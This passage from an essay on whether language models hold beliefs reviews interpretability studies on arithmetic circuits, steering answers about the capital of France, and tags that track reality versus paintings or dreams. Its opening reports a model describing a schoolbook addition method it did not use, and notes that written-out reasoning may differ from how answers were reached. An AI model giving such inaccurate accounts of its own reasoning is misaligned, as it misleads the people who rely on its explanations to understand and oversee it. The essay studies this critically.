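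When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1, but it had not used that method. The reasoning that models wrote out in the study of Moore's paradox may also differ from how they reached their answers.

Both findings show that the model's output depends on intermediate results inside it, which counts against the idea that it merely replays stored answers. They don't establish belief, because a calculator also has intermediate results, and changing one changes what it displays. To show that the Texas features belong to a belief that Dallas is in Texas, researchers would need to find that the same change also altered many other outputs in suitable ways, such as the model's directions for driving to Dallas or its account of which laws apply there. The researchers also report that their method gave them satisfying insight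 into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Changing a model's mind about Paris

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to belief. They told models, for example, that according to some source the capital of France is New York, then asked what the capital of France is. They used only factual questions that a model answered correctly without such a prompt, so what it read conflicted with what it had stored.

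To measure the conflict, the researchers took the model's inner state at each layer for each step of its reply. They inserted each state into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in a sentence beginning "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's *dominance* is the share of inner states that produced text mentioning it. For example, a 100-step reply from a model with 80 layers gives 8,000 states. If 2,000 of them yield Paris and 1,200 yield New York, their dominance scores are 0.25 and 0.15, and Paris leads by 0.10.

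The researchers tested both kinds of dependence. They varied the source given in the input, from an encyclopedia to an anonymous Reddit post, and told the model to trust either the user or its own knowledge. These changes shifted the balance between the two answers inside Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They then intervened on the inner states to strengthen one answer, and the final answer followed in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. In a further experiment, models that had seen some examples often predicted the dominance scores of their own inner states better than chance.

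Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these states beliefs because they guide what the model does. That is a generous use of the word, since a person who reads that the capital of France is New York and thinks it ridiculous also has a state about New York. Averaging over a whole reply reduces the effect of passing mentions, but some prompts also told the model to treat the user's claims as authoritative. A person who followed that instruction would say "New York" and still believe the answer was Paris, like Pelczar's atheist playing a believer on stage. We therefore can't tell from the final answer whether the model changed its belief or only played a role. It would help to check whether a model with a strengthened "New York" state also gave the wrong language for New York's street signs, or directed a visitor to New York to see the French parliament.

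### The cup in the painting

Telling belief from pretence would be easier if models kept track of which statements hold in reality and which hold only in a story or in somebody's opinion. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran three models of about 3 billion parameters on short texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other texts replaced the painting with a dream, a film, the past or a character's belief.

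The researchers found evidence that the models store the colours separately from a tag that controls which colour they use. The tag is a pattern of activity, and copying it from one text to another made the model switch, for instance, from the cup's real colour to its colour in the painting. A pattern found by training on one kind of text also worked on the others, far better than random patterns did. So a single mechanism seems to handle paintings, dreams and characters' beliefs.

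Here one small change redirects many answers, a kind of internal dependence that the exhaustive table lacks. But a search for such patterns faces a version of Putnam's problem with the rock. If researchers may match a network's states to the steps of a program in any way they like, they can match any network to any program. Steele and colleagues cite work that makes this point, and they guard against the problem by allowing only simple, linear patterns and checking that a pattern works in cases it wasn't trained on. There would be no reason to expect a match invented after the fact to work in those cases.

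The beliefs in these texts belong to characters. A model that distinguishes "Alice believes the cup is green" from "the cup is blue" can represent what Alice believes, but it doesn't follow that the model itself believes the cup is blue. A novelist's notes can record the same distinction, though only the model uses it to answer questions.

In another experiment, the researchers added a rule that assigned objects to people by colour. They could then change whom the model chose without making the same change to the colour it reported. Different patterns of activity controlled the inference and the report. In a person, we would expect one belief about the cup's colour to guide both. If someone said the cup was blue but kept handing it to the person assigned green objects, we would wonder what colour they thought it was.
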